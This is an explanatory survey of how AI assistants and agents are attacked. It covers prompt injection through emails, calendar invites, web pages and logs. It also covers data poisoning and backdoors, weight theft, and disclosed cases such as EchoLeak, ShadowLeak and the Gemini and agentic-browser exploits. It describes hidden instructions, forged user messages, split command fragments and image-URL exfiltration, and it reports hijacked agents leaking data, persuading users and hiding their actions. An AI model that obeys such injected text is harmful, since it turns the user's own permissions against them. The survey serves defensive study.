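# AI systems as an attack surface: prompt injection, poisoning, model theft and the debate at hacker conferences

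## What part of an AI system can be attacked?

The attack surface of an AI system is every point where an attacker can put something into the system or get something out of it. In an ordinary program, those points are mostly network connections, input fields and the software libraries the program uses. A system built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has all of these as well as the text the model reads while it works, the data it was trained on, and the file of numbers that training produced. Researchers have demonstrated attacks through all of these points, often on stage at conferences such as Black Hat and DEF CON. Black Hat, held in Las Vegas each August, is for security professionals and offers training courses followed by talks on newly found weaknesses. DEF CON follows in the same city within days, and is larger, cheaper and more informal,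 with hacking contests and volunteer-run "villages" alongside the talks.

### Models and agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web. They then adjust the weights further using smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training data, far more than any staff could read beforehand.

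Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It receives the information for each task through the context window, the single sequence of text it reads before producing its next output. The application assembles that sequence from the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents the software has looked up. Looking up documents and adding them to the context is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model processes all of this as one stream, although a designer thinks of the parts as different kinds of text. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model has no built-in line between data and instructions.

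An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can act as well as write. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as sending email, running code or fetching a web page. To use a tool, the model outputs text that names it and fills in the details. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then carries out the call and adds the result to the context window for the next round.

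*From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) is a Black Hat talk by two members of NVIDIA's AI red team, who attack systems with permission to find their weaknesses. It grades agents by autonomy. The least autonomous agents make a fixed chain of calls in a known order. At the next level, the path branches depending on what the user or a tool supplies, but a defender can still trace every route. Once an agent can loop, the number of possible routes grows exponentially, and it becomes impractical to list in advance everywhere malicious text might reach.

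### One request through an office assistant

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) divides an agent's work into stages, from input to the display of the answer, and names a security weakness at each. An invented example is an office assistant that can search an employee's mailbox and the company's shared drive, and can send email. The employee types, "Find out what our supplier Harlow wants for the renewal, and send the finance team a summary."

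The message is the first point of attack, although here the employee is presumably honest. On a public chatbot, the person typing may be the attacker. If several people share one assistant, the software also has to identify who is giving the instruction and check whose permissions apply.

Next the software builds the context window from the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, and perhaps notes that the assistant saved in earlier sessions. An outsider may have written some of this text. Many agents connect to outside tools and data through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the supplier of a tool also writes its description. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a malicious MCP server that extracts private data by hiding instructions in those descriptions. Saved notes can also steer an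 unrelated task weeks later if they contain a supposed fact that the assistant summarised from a hostile document.

Then the assistant searches for "Harlow". Anyone who knows the employee's address can send a message that this search will find. Lynch and Harang illustrated this with Microsoft's Copilot and a planted email. The email instructs the model to request the user's login details if the user ever asks about payroll, and then to offer a link that sends those details to the attacker's site. Retrieval can also leak data without any hostile text. Dehghantanha (2026) points out in *SoK*, a systematization of research on agent security, that a search index that ignores access rights will return documents the user has no right to see.

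The assembled text then goes to the model, which usually runs on a cloud provider's servers. An attacker with access to those servers could read or alter the text. An attacker who tampered with the training data or the weights months earlier doesn't need that access, because the altered behaviour is already part of the model.

The model outputs a call to the email tool, and the software sends the summary with the employee's authority, so a bad plan takes effect at this step. If a sentence in one of Harlow's messages has redirected the model, the summary may go to a different address, with different attachments. Such a sentence has several chances to redirect the model, because the model plans again each time a tool result adds new text to the loop.

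Last, the application displays the answer, a step that Díaz and colleagues also list as a weak point. If the display loads images from any address the model writes, that address can contain private data, and fetching the image sends the data to whoever runs the server. Moving private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration, and here it happens without the employee clicking on anything.

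### Five groups of entry points

Security engineers classify losses by whether they affect confidentiality (an attacker learns something private), integrity (an attacker makes the system give wrong answers or take wrong actions) or availability (an attacker stops the system from working). For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on a model's outputs.

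The points of attack in the office example fall into five groups.

| Entry point | What the attacker must control | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Content read at run time | Any text that reaches the context window: an email, file, web page or message | Secrecy of whatever the agent can read; integrity of its answers and actions; sometimes availability |
| Training data | Some of the documents, example answers or ratings that the developer trains on | Mainly integrity, for every user of the resulting model |
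| Tools and agent software | A tool, plug-in or software package, or an input that reaches a flaw in one | All three, up to the limit of the agent's permissions |
| Serving infrastructure | The machines or software that run the model, or enough requests to exhaust them | Secrecy and integrity of many users' traffic; availability |
| Weights | A copy of the file, the ability to alter it, or enough queries to infer part of it | Secrecy of the model; integrity if the attacker can change it |

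The easiest way to attack an AI system is through content it reads at run time. Dehghantanha describes the preconditions as minimal, since an attacker only needs to supply input or host a page that an agent will visit. Most discussion concerns stolen data and hijacked actions, but NIST also lists attacks on availability. With a short hidden instruction, an attacker can make a model do a long, pointless task before it answers, or tell it that it may not use its search tool.

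Attacks on training data, called data poisoning, require more patience because the attacker must act before training and the material must survive the developer's filters. Some large datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Planting a false document in a company's search index is often called poisoning too, but it does not change the model's weights, so it belongs with attacks on content read at run time. Deleting the document removes the cause, whereas a poisoned model may need retraining.

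Tools and agent software add the same kinds of flaws found in ordinary code. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws, across 11 agent frameworks, that let an outsider run programs on the host machine. Lynch and Harang say that most "AI" vulnerabilities need a conventional one to have any impact, which suggests that much of the defence is conventional too.

NIST leaves attacks on the serving platform to traditional cybersecurity. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of machine-learning attacks, but anyone running an AI system still has to worry about the platform. The servers handle many customers' prompts and hold the model's weights in memory, so one break-in can expose both. Attackers with ordinary access can also overload the servers with queries crafted to consume unusual amounts of computation, or run up the bill if the victim pays by use.

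Unlike the other parts of the system, the weights are worth stealing in themselves. Copying the weights file gives a thief the whole model. Querying a model from outside reveals less. NIST reports that Carlini and colleagues used queries to recover the internal width and one layer of production models. A thief with the full weights can train away the model's refusals and search for hostile inputs with complete knowledge of how the model computes. Hostile inputs found on one model sometimes work on others.

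Other taxonomies divide the attack surface differently. Dehghantanha uses eight categories, including separate ones for memory and for communication among agents. Chu uses seven layers and objects to sorting by type of attack, arguing that a designer cannot tell from a label such as "injection" which component to protect. Chu also sorts attacks by how long their effects take to appear. In the resulting grid, only 9 of 144 entries (from 116 papers) concern slow-acting attacks on groups of agents, on the wider ecosystem of tools and suppliers, or on governance. That looks like a gap in the academic literature, although only one person did the coding. The search method also largely excluded Black Hat and DEF CON talks and vendors' advisories, so practitioners may know more about these attacks than the count suggests.

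### Vulnerabilities, exploits, threat models and CVEs

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit. NIST's *vulnerability* glossary entry includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the system itself. An exploit is the means of misusing the weakness. The lecture notes in Brooklyn College's *Information Security* call it a tool, such as a piece of software. In the office assistant, the display that loads images from any address is a vulnerability, and an email written to take advantage of it is an exploit. According to the engineering association IEEE, a vulnerability does harm only if an attacker is able to use it and has a path to it.

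A threat model sets out those missing parts: who might attack, what they can control, what they are after and what the defender assumes. The five kinds of attacker in Dehghantanha's are an outsider with no special access, someone who controls content the agent will read, a supplier of compromised components, an insider, and an outside service that an attacker has taken over. It also assumes that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Calling a system secure means little without a threat model. For example, the office assistant might be safe from strangers who can only probe the company's network but vulnerable to anyone who can send it email.

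A CVE is an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology* page, each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. CVE-2024-12366, which Lynch and Harang presented at Black Hat, concerns PandasAI, software that answers plain-language questions about tables of data. PandasAI has a model write Python code and runs it on the host machine, so an attacker could word a question carefully to make the host run code of their choosing.

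The CVE catalogue works well for a flaw like this one, which is in a named product that somebody can repair. It works much less well for the general tendency of language models to act on injected text, because that tendency isn't specific to one product. The number of CVEs is therefore a poor measure of how exposed AI systems are.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text from an attacker that makes a model act against the intent of its user or operator. It is called indirect prompt injection when the text is in content the model fetches, such as an email, web page or file. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to break its developer's rules. The wording of the two can be identical, and NIST notes that indirect injections borrow jailbreak techniques. They differ in who the attacker is and who is harmed.

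David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The attacker is the candidate, who has no access to the system, and the victim is the recruiter, who relies on the score. When a user coaxes a chatbot into giving a recipe for napalm, the user is the attacker and nobody has deceived them. The harm is to the developer's reputation, or to anyone hurt by what the user does next.

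The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, titled a post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" because he kept seeing people confuse them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he (simonw, 2025) writes that developers who take prompt injection to mean tricking a chatbot into an embarrassing answer conclude that it is the model vendor's problem, and they ignore a weakness that exposes their own users.

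The term "prompt injection" is not used consistently. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" when the attacker is the system's main user, and some cases are borderline. A customer who persuades a car dealer's chatbot to quote a huge discount is a user attacking the system, much like a jailbreaker, but the dealer who operates it bears the loss. This counts as prompt injection because the customer's text works against the operator's intent.

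The distinction also affects which remedies make sense. A company can suspend the account of someone who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but in an indirect injection the account belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not have one.

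## Why does prompt injection work?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one run of text and can rely only on what it learned in training to tell one author's words from another's. The software around the model starts with a separate record for each source. In the office assistant, these are the operator's instructions, the employee's request and the emails from Harlow. The software joins them into one text before passing them to the model.

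### From separate messages to one sequence

The application stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system for the operator's instructions, user for the employee, assistant for the model's earlier output, and tool for fetched content. At this stage an ordinary program could still check the role and ignore any instructions in a fetched email.

Next, a template joins the messages into a single string, with markers around each one that name its role. Harlow's email goes between markers for tool output. A program then cuts the string into tokens and replaces each token, including the markers, with a number. Providers insert the markers automatically, so an outsider normally can't forge one by typing it into an email.

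The model then calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

P(next token | system prompt, request, email, and everything else in the context window)

Any token in the model's context can raise or lower the probability of the next token, and no step in the calculation checks a token's role before using it. In an operating system, by contrast, when a program without permission tries to overwrite a protected file, separate code refuses the request, whatever the program contains. A role marker is also part of the model's input, and it has an effect because the model was trained on many examples in which the right continuation depended on it.

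Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace role markers back to a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they were given, so they might follow a question with another question. People got answers by writing "User:" and "Assistant:" in front of the lines, and developers later turned those labels into formal markers. The markers now also show how far to trust each piece of text.

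To measure how well role markers do their job, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five markers. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to identify the marker. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the marker's effect. They ran it on a conversation about gardening that included the model's private reasoning. The probe gave the reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was inside user markers. In that last case, the probability of "user" was 2%. Style alone had nearly the same effect inside the model as the correct marker, and it outweighed the marker when the two conflicted.

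The same thing happened with text written like a user's request, which indirect injections usually imitate. Across four models and 200 real conversations, such text still registered as the user's at 76 to 88% when it was inside tool markers.

This confusion also seems to cause successful attacks. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests, written in the target model's own style. When they reworded the forgeries neutrally but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones, so the quality of the argument hardly mattered. They also hid one fixed command in web pages and varied only the text around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the command registered least as user text, and 70% where it registered most. Simply stating that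 the next words came from the user was often enough to make the command register more as user text.

The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for the largest models. But the experiments are good evidence that the marker is one of several cues, and the attacker controls the others.

### How the problem came to light

The company Preamble found the weakness before it had a name. According to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), it reported the weakness privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. The report stayed private until September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) credits Jon Cefalu with that report and Riley Goodside with the first public demonstration.

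Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt instead. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when Goodside's prompt included a warning that the text might contain a trick. A day later, on 12 September, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the problem after SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases. That week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to accuse a US senator of being a serial killer.

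In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published in November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro put such tricks into a framework for assembling and testing attack prompts. They studied goal hijacking, which replaces the application's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which reveals the operator's hidden instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. According to the *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Perez and Ribeiro also noticed that models were highly sensitive to delimiters, the characters that separate parts of a text. This fits the later finding that formatting can change how a model processes a passage.

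In all these cases the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They built mock assistants with search, email and memory, and also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat. One injection told Bing Chat to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion. The chatbot made small talk about work, learned that the user was a journalist, and later offered a link with the name scrambled inside it. The model generated this persuasion from the goal alone. Bing Chat also followed injected text of a kind that its filter blocked when a user typed it. These demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but they did not include success rates, so its reliability remained unclear.

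### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting a visitor's username between two quotation marks. A visitor who includes a quotation mark in the name can end it early, and the database will treat whatever follows as a command, perhaps one that deletes the table of users. The database receives code and data in a single string, much as a model does.

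The standard remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a gap in it:

`select * from users where username = ?`

The program passes the username separately, to fill the place of the question mark. The structure of the command is already fixed, so even if the username is full of SQL, the database just looks for a user with that name. This protection doesn't depend on recognising hostile input, so it also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

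In 2022 Willison hoped for a model that would accept instructions in one field and data in another. An OpenAI editing model already had two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked. By April 2023 Willison considered building such a model extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. Separate fields in the interface don't help if the text from both influences the model in the same way.

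Quotation marks don't help much either. Goodside tried putting the text for translation inside a quoted string in JSON, a data format with strict rules about where a string ends. Brian Mastenbrook got around this with text that looked like a finished translation followed by a new request. The text was still a single string under JSON's rules, but the model does not run a parser that applies those rules.

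A database can use a username without understanding it because it only has to compare characters, but a model has to process an email's meaning to summarise it. That meaning has to affect the output, so blocking the email's influence would stop the attack but also make the summary useless.

David C argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect the same kind of fix. SQL injection became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults, but prompt injection may never have an equivalent of the parameterised query. David C instead calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they should assume some risk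 will remain and limit the damage.

The comparison with SQL injection still describes the flaw well, since both attacks start with trusted and untrusted text in one string, but it is little help in fixing it. In Willison (2022), *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, the engineer known as Glyph explains that defences against SQL injection correct errors of syntax. A sentence that hijacks a model may be grammatical English, with no such error to correct.

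### How injected text reaches a model

Any input that is converted to tokens can carry an injection. Text on a web page can reach the model even if a human reader can't see it. Greshake and colleagues put their injection in HTML comments, which browsers don't display, on a page the user had open beside Bing Chat. An attacker can also push a hostile page up the search rankings so that assistants find it, or send the injection by email, choosing who receives it and when.

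Greshake and colleagues also described several less direct routes:

- A website can slip extra words into text that a user copies and then pastes into a chatbot.
- An image can contain instructions for a model that reads pictures.
- A comment in a software package can influence a coding assistant, although this worked much less well inside larger programs.
- A short injection can tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so that a filter on the first page sees very little.

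Calendar entries are useful to attackers because strangers can often send invitations, and an assistant reads them when its user asks about the day ahead. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nassi and colleagues in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a person, extract data and turn on a boiler.

Log files often contain text from outsiders, such as the username in a failed login, even though they look like internal records. A model that reviews the logs for a security team will read that text. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that spread an injection over several log entries.

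A voice assistant that works from a transcript has the same weakness, because the caller's words enter the context window alongside the operator's instructions. Pixel Envy's *Prompt Injection Attacks Against GPT-3*, a blog post responding to Willison's series, compared the attack to fraudsters talking call-centre staff into revealing customers' details, and predicted that more call-centre work would move to automated systems.

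### False facts and split instructions

Many early injections contained an obvious command to ignore earlier instructions. Developers can train a model to resist such commands or filter them out, so researchers have looked for attacks that don't use them.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, define indirect injection by authority instead of wording. Content counts as an attack if it is meant to influence a decision its source has no right to make. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells it to base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains a false claim that would raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent carries on with its assigned task but gets the amount wrong. Zhang and colleagues call this task tampering.

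The researchers wrote 90 cases set in simulated workplaces and tested five models on them. In each case, they kept the harmful outcome the same and varied what the planted text misrepresented. The table gives average attack success rates with no defence and with a filter that detects and removes suspicious text.

| What the text tries to change | Example in the refund case | No defence | With filter |
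|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Asks for a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Says policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Expected consequences | Says a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Says the system can't process a smaller amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | Says the $899.99 shown leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
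| The current facts | Says the authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter removed most attacks that stated a goal, but it was much less effective against false facts, which look like ordinary details of a dispute. Restricting which tools the agent could call barely helped, lowering the attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. The agent was supposed to issue a refund, so the call looked normal.

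Attacks could work better or worse in real use than in the tests. Each test request stated which record had authority, and real users often leave that out. But the planted text always fit the task, which a real attacker can't count on.

Lee and colleagues kept the command but split it into two incomplete fragments, placed in a long stretch of harmless text. For example, one fragment might contain the action and the other the recipient. A separate cue prompts the agent to find and combine them. An automated search runs the attack against the target agent, scores the result and rewrites the fragments, for up to 129 runs.

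With about 8,000 tokens of harmless filler text, the attack succeeded in 61.4% of tests on average across seven models. The same search with a complete instruction succeeded in 32.8%, and fixed fragments with no search succeeded in 5.1%. On four of the models, fragments never succeeded without the filler but succeeded 75.3% of the time with it. When the fragments arrived in separate tool outputs, with 16,000 tokens of filler, the attack succeeded 47.6% of the time. A scanner that checks one email at a time might therefore never check the whole instruction.

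Results varied by model, from 8.6% on GPT-5.6-Luna to 91.4% on Gemma-4-31B in the 8,000-token test. The attacker also needs a copy of the target to practise on. The cue is a command in fetched content, so a model that reliably ignored all such commands would be safe from this attack. It might still be vulnerable to the false refund claim, which doesn't have to contain a command.

### Is the flaw inherent?

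*Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents in healthcare, calls prompt injection "a structural feature, not a fixable bug", because instructions and data are tokens in the same context window. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP, similarly says that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges within the sequence of tokens (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

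One reply is that people have the same weakness. Employees receive instructions and information through the same eyes and ears, and fraudsters deceive them every day. On this view, vulnerability to injection is a matter of degree, and a model that follows injected instructions rarely enough would be as acceptable as a careful employee.

*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, begins with a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would hand over the money. In a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Schneier and Raghavan describe overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, which implies they can be adjusted, and the lack of a reflex to stop and check as an engineering deficiency. They write that resistance to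 injection needs fundamental advances in AI science.

The argument is clearer if we separate two failures. One is that the model fails to keep track of who wrote what. The software records that an email came from outside, but the model may still process a sentence in it as the user's. Current models have this flaw, and the comparison with people doesn't excuse it, but it may not be permanent. Ye and colleagues leave open whether a different design or training method could keep roles separate inside the model, and they list several attempts to mark each token with its source.

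The other failure would remain even if the model could always identify the source of a text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email in which the sender asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent can correctly identify the sender and still be unable to determine whether the approval is real. If it ignores all such claims, it will block genuine requests.

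The proof compares two situations that the agent cannot tell apart by any check it can make. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker invented it. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both. The attack succeeds with probability p, and the genuine request fails with probability 1 − p. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

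The proof doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every system. With a digital signature or a call to the department head, a system could tell the two apart. The proof also doesn't depend on tokens or neural networks, so it would apply equally to a human clerk. In this respect the comparison with people is right, and better ways of checking claims would help both people and AI systems.

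Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiments show how much an attacker can gain from a model's confusion about sources. A user asked an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read and summarise email, and an attacking model tried to make it send a reply. Ready-made emails not tuned against the assistant worked in 0.67% of cases. The attacking model's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, and with up to 45 attempts per case it succeeded in 96.7%. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread, which the assistant then treated as the user's permission. Checking the user's sent mail could have exposed many of these forgeries.

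The comparison with people fails because attackers can make many more attempts on a model. Unlike a fraudster deceiving a clerk, an attacker with access to a similar assistant can try 45 versions of a lie, erase the assistant's memory after each one, and then send the successful version to other people's assistants. The experiment's best emails worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Resistance to injection is a matter of degree, as the reply says, but a failure rate that would be excellent in an employee can still leave a model easy to attack.

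## How does an injected instruction become real harm?

An injected instruction does harm when the software around the model acts on the model's output, using permissions that someone granted for ordinary work. How much harm it does depends mostly on those permissions.

### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose the office assistant can read the employee's mailbox, search the company's private files and load web addresses. Unlike the earlier version, it can't send email. An attacker posing as the supplier, Harlow, writes to the employee about the renewal. The message includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the company's budget for the contract and load a web address that contains the figure. The next morning, the employee asks the assistant to summarize Harlow's messages.

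| Step | Permission it uses | Where the chain could break |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | The mailbox accepts mail from strangers | A spam filter rejects the email |
| The assistant reads the email | Reading the mailbox | The software leaves out mail from unknown senders, or a filter removes the hidden passage |
| The model outputs a request to search for the budget | None; this step depends on the model's training | The model ignores the instruction and carries on with the summary |
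| The software searches the private files | Searching files with the employee's access rights | The software turns off file search for tasks that only concern email |
| The software loads the attacker's address | Loading web addresses | The software allows only approved addresses, or asks the employee first |
| The employee reads a normal-looking summary | None | Someone notices the request in a log, although the figure has already gone |

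The theft fails if any of the first five steps fails, but every way of blocking a step has a drawback. An assistant that ignores mail from strangers is little use to a sales team, and an employee who has to approve every web page may soon approve them without looking.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a real attack that closely matches this example. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when connected to a Gmail account. An email with visually hidden instructions made the tool search the inbox for sensitive data and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the research service itself, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have no record of it. OpenAI learned of the problem in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

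### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

When the assistant searches for the budget, the file store checks whether the employee is allowed to open it. The employee is, so the search goes through without anyone stealing a password or breaking an access rule. This makes the assistant a confused deputy. It has the employee's authority, but the attacker chose the request, and nothing in the request distinguishes it from one the employee wanted.

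Giving the assistant fewer permissions helps with this, but stronger passwords don't. Willison, posting as simonw, calls the most dangerous combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The mailbox provides the first two, because it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. The ability to load web addresses provides the third. If the assistant loses that ability, and its display doesn't load images or show links, an injection can still spoil the summary but can't send the budget out.

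Willison lists 14 cases of this kind of data theft in products from April 2023 to February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the system. The injection might still work after such a fix, and it becomes dangerous again if a new route opens. Vendors also can't protect users who themselves combine tools from several suppliers.

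Permissions can change after a user has approved them. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports a study by the security firm PromptArmor of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 changed within six weeks. The Dropbox connector grew from 8 tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could.

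The trifecta is a rule about data theft. An attacker who wants to delete files or change a refund needs only a system that reads untrusted content and has a tool that can do the damage, even if the system has no way to send data out.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use it to steal data by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' disclosure. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant. Instructions in the email then made Copilot put sensitive information from the context window into a web address in its answer.

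Microsoft had several protections against this, and the attack got past each of them:

- A classifier looked for injections in incoming text. The researchers worded the email as a normal business request to its human reader, and the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised one way of writing a link but missed another.
- A link needs a click. The researchers used an image instead, which the employee's software loaded automatically.
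- A browser rule limited images to approved sites. One approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on.

The email also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer. The employee would have seen only what looked like a broken image. Aim Labs demonstrated one chain of steps, first in a version that needed a click and then in one that didn't. The second version is usually called "zero-click", although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question.

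Microsoft started fixing the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, by April 2025 and finished in May. The fix was on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The details came out on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw.

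*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on Copilot that was found in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link using invisible characters, but the user had to click the link. EchoLeak, a later attack on the same product, removed the need for a click, which was its main advance. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, but they go too far when they describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical.

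### Calendar invitations that control Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through emails, shared documents and, most often, calendar invitation titles. The victim only had to ask Gemini about upcoming events, and Gemini read the planted title along with the genuine ones.

Google had tried to limit what one compromised part of the system could do. A central model plans the work and passes tasks to smaller agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home appliances. The smaller agents can't call each other, but the calendar agent's output, including the planted title, goes back to the central model. The title contained an instruction to wait until the user said something like "thanks" and then use the home agent. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the week's events, the central model opened the windows.

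The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks across the web, mobile and Google Assistant versions. The attacks made Gemini produce abuse and spam, delete appointments, and reveal emails and meetings. On a phone, the assistant could also open other apps. The researchers used this to locate the user through a web browser and stream video of them through Zoom, so an attacker could use permissions the user had given to Zoom but not to Gemini. One of the five types of threat they analyzed was planting a lasting false memory, for which they relied on an earlier demonstration.

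The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Their likelihood score measures how easy an attack is to prepare, including the equipment, expertise and time it takes, rather than how often it succeeds. They tested the attacks only on their own accounts. Some users' calendar settings block invitations from strangers, although a spouse or colleague could get past those. The work is strong evidence that such attacks are easy to prepare, but weaker evidence that they work reliably.

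The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By publication, Google had added more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that detect injected text. Nassi and colleagues estimated that mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its live products.

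### Agents inside the browser

A browser agent reads pages, clicks and types for a user who may already be signed in to email, a bank and a company's systems. A browser's same-origin policy normally stops code on one site from reading or changing another, but an agent that can see several sites at once can carry information between them.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven agentic browsers early that year. In their attack, a hostile page embeds part of another site. When the user asks for a summary, an injection makes the agent include the embedded content and type the result into a form that submits itself. The full attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the attack, but the researchers did not demonstrate a complete theft on those three. The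 attack also requires the other site to allow embedding, which reduces the number of targets. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection.

The security company Zenity went further with a group of attacks it calls PleaseFix. Zenity (2026) disclosed the first of them, on Comet, in March. In August it presented attacks on five products at Black Hat, as CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported. These examples come from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*:

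| Product | How the attack began | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email, and a request to summarise the inbox | Leaked Gmail messages, shared the victim's whole Google Drive, and took over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation that the user asked the agent to accept | Leaked files from the computer and took over a password manager |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A link under a popular social media post | Sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account |
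| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browsing history | Deleted servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account |
| Copilot in Edge | False entries in the browsing history | Leaked the rest of the browsing history |

The attack on Claude worked even in the mode that asks for approval before acting, so a confirmation step doesn't always stop an attack. Perplexity responded to the Comet attack by blocking the agent's access to local files. Zenity got around the block twice by writing file addresses in other forms.

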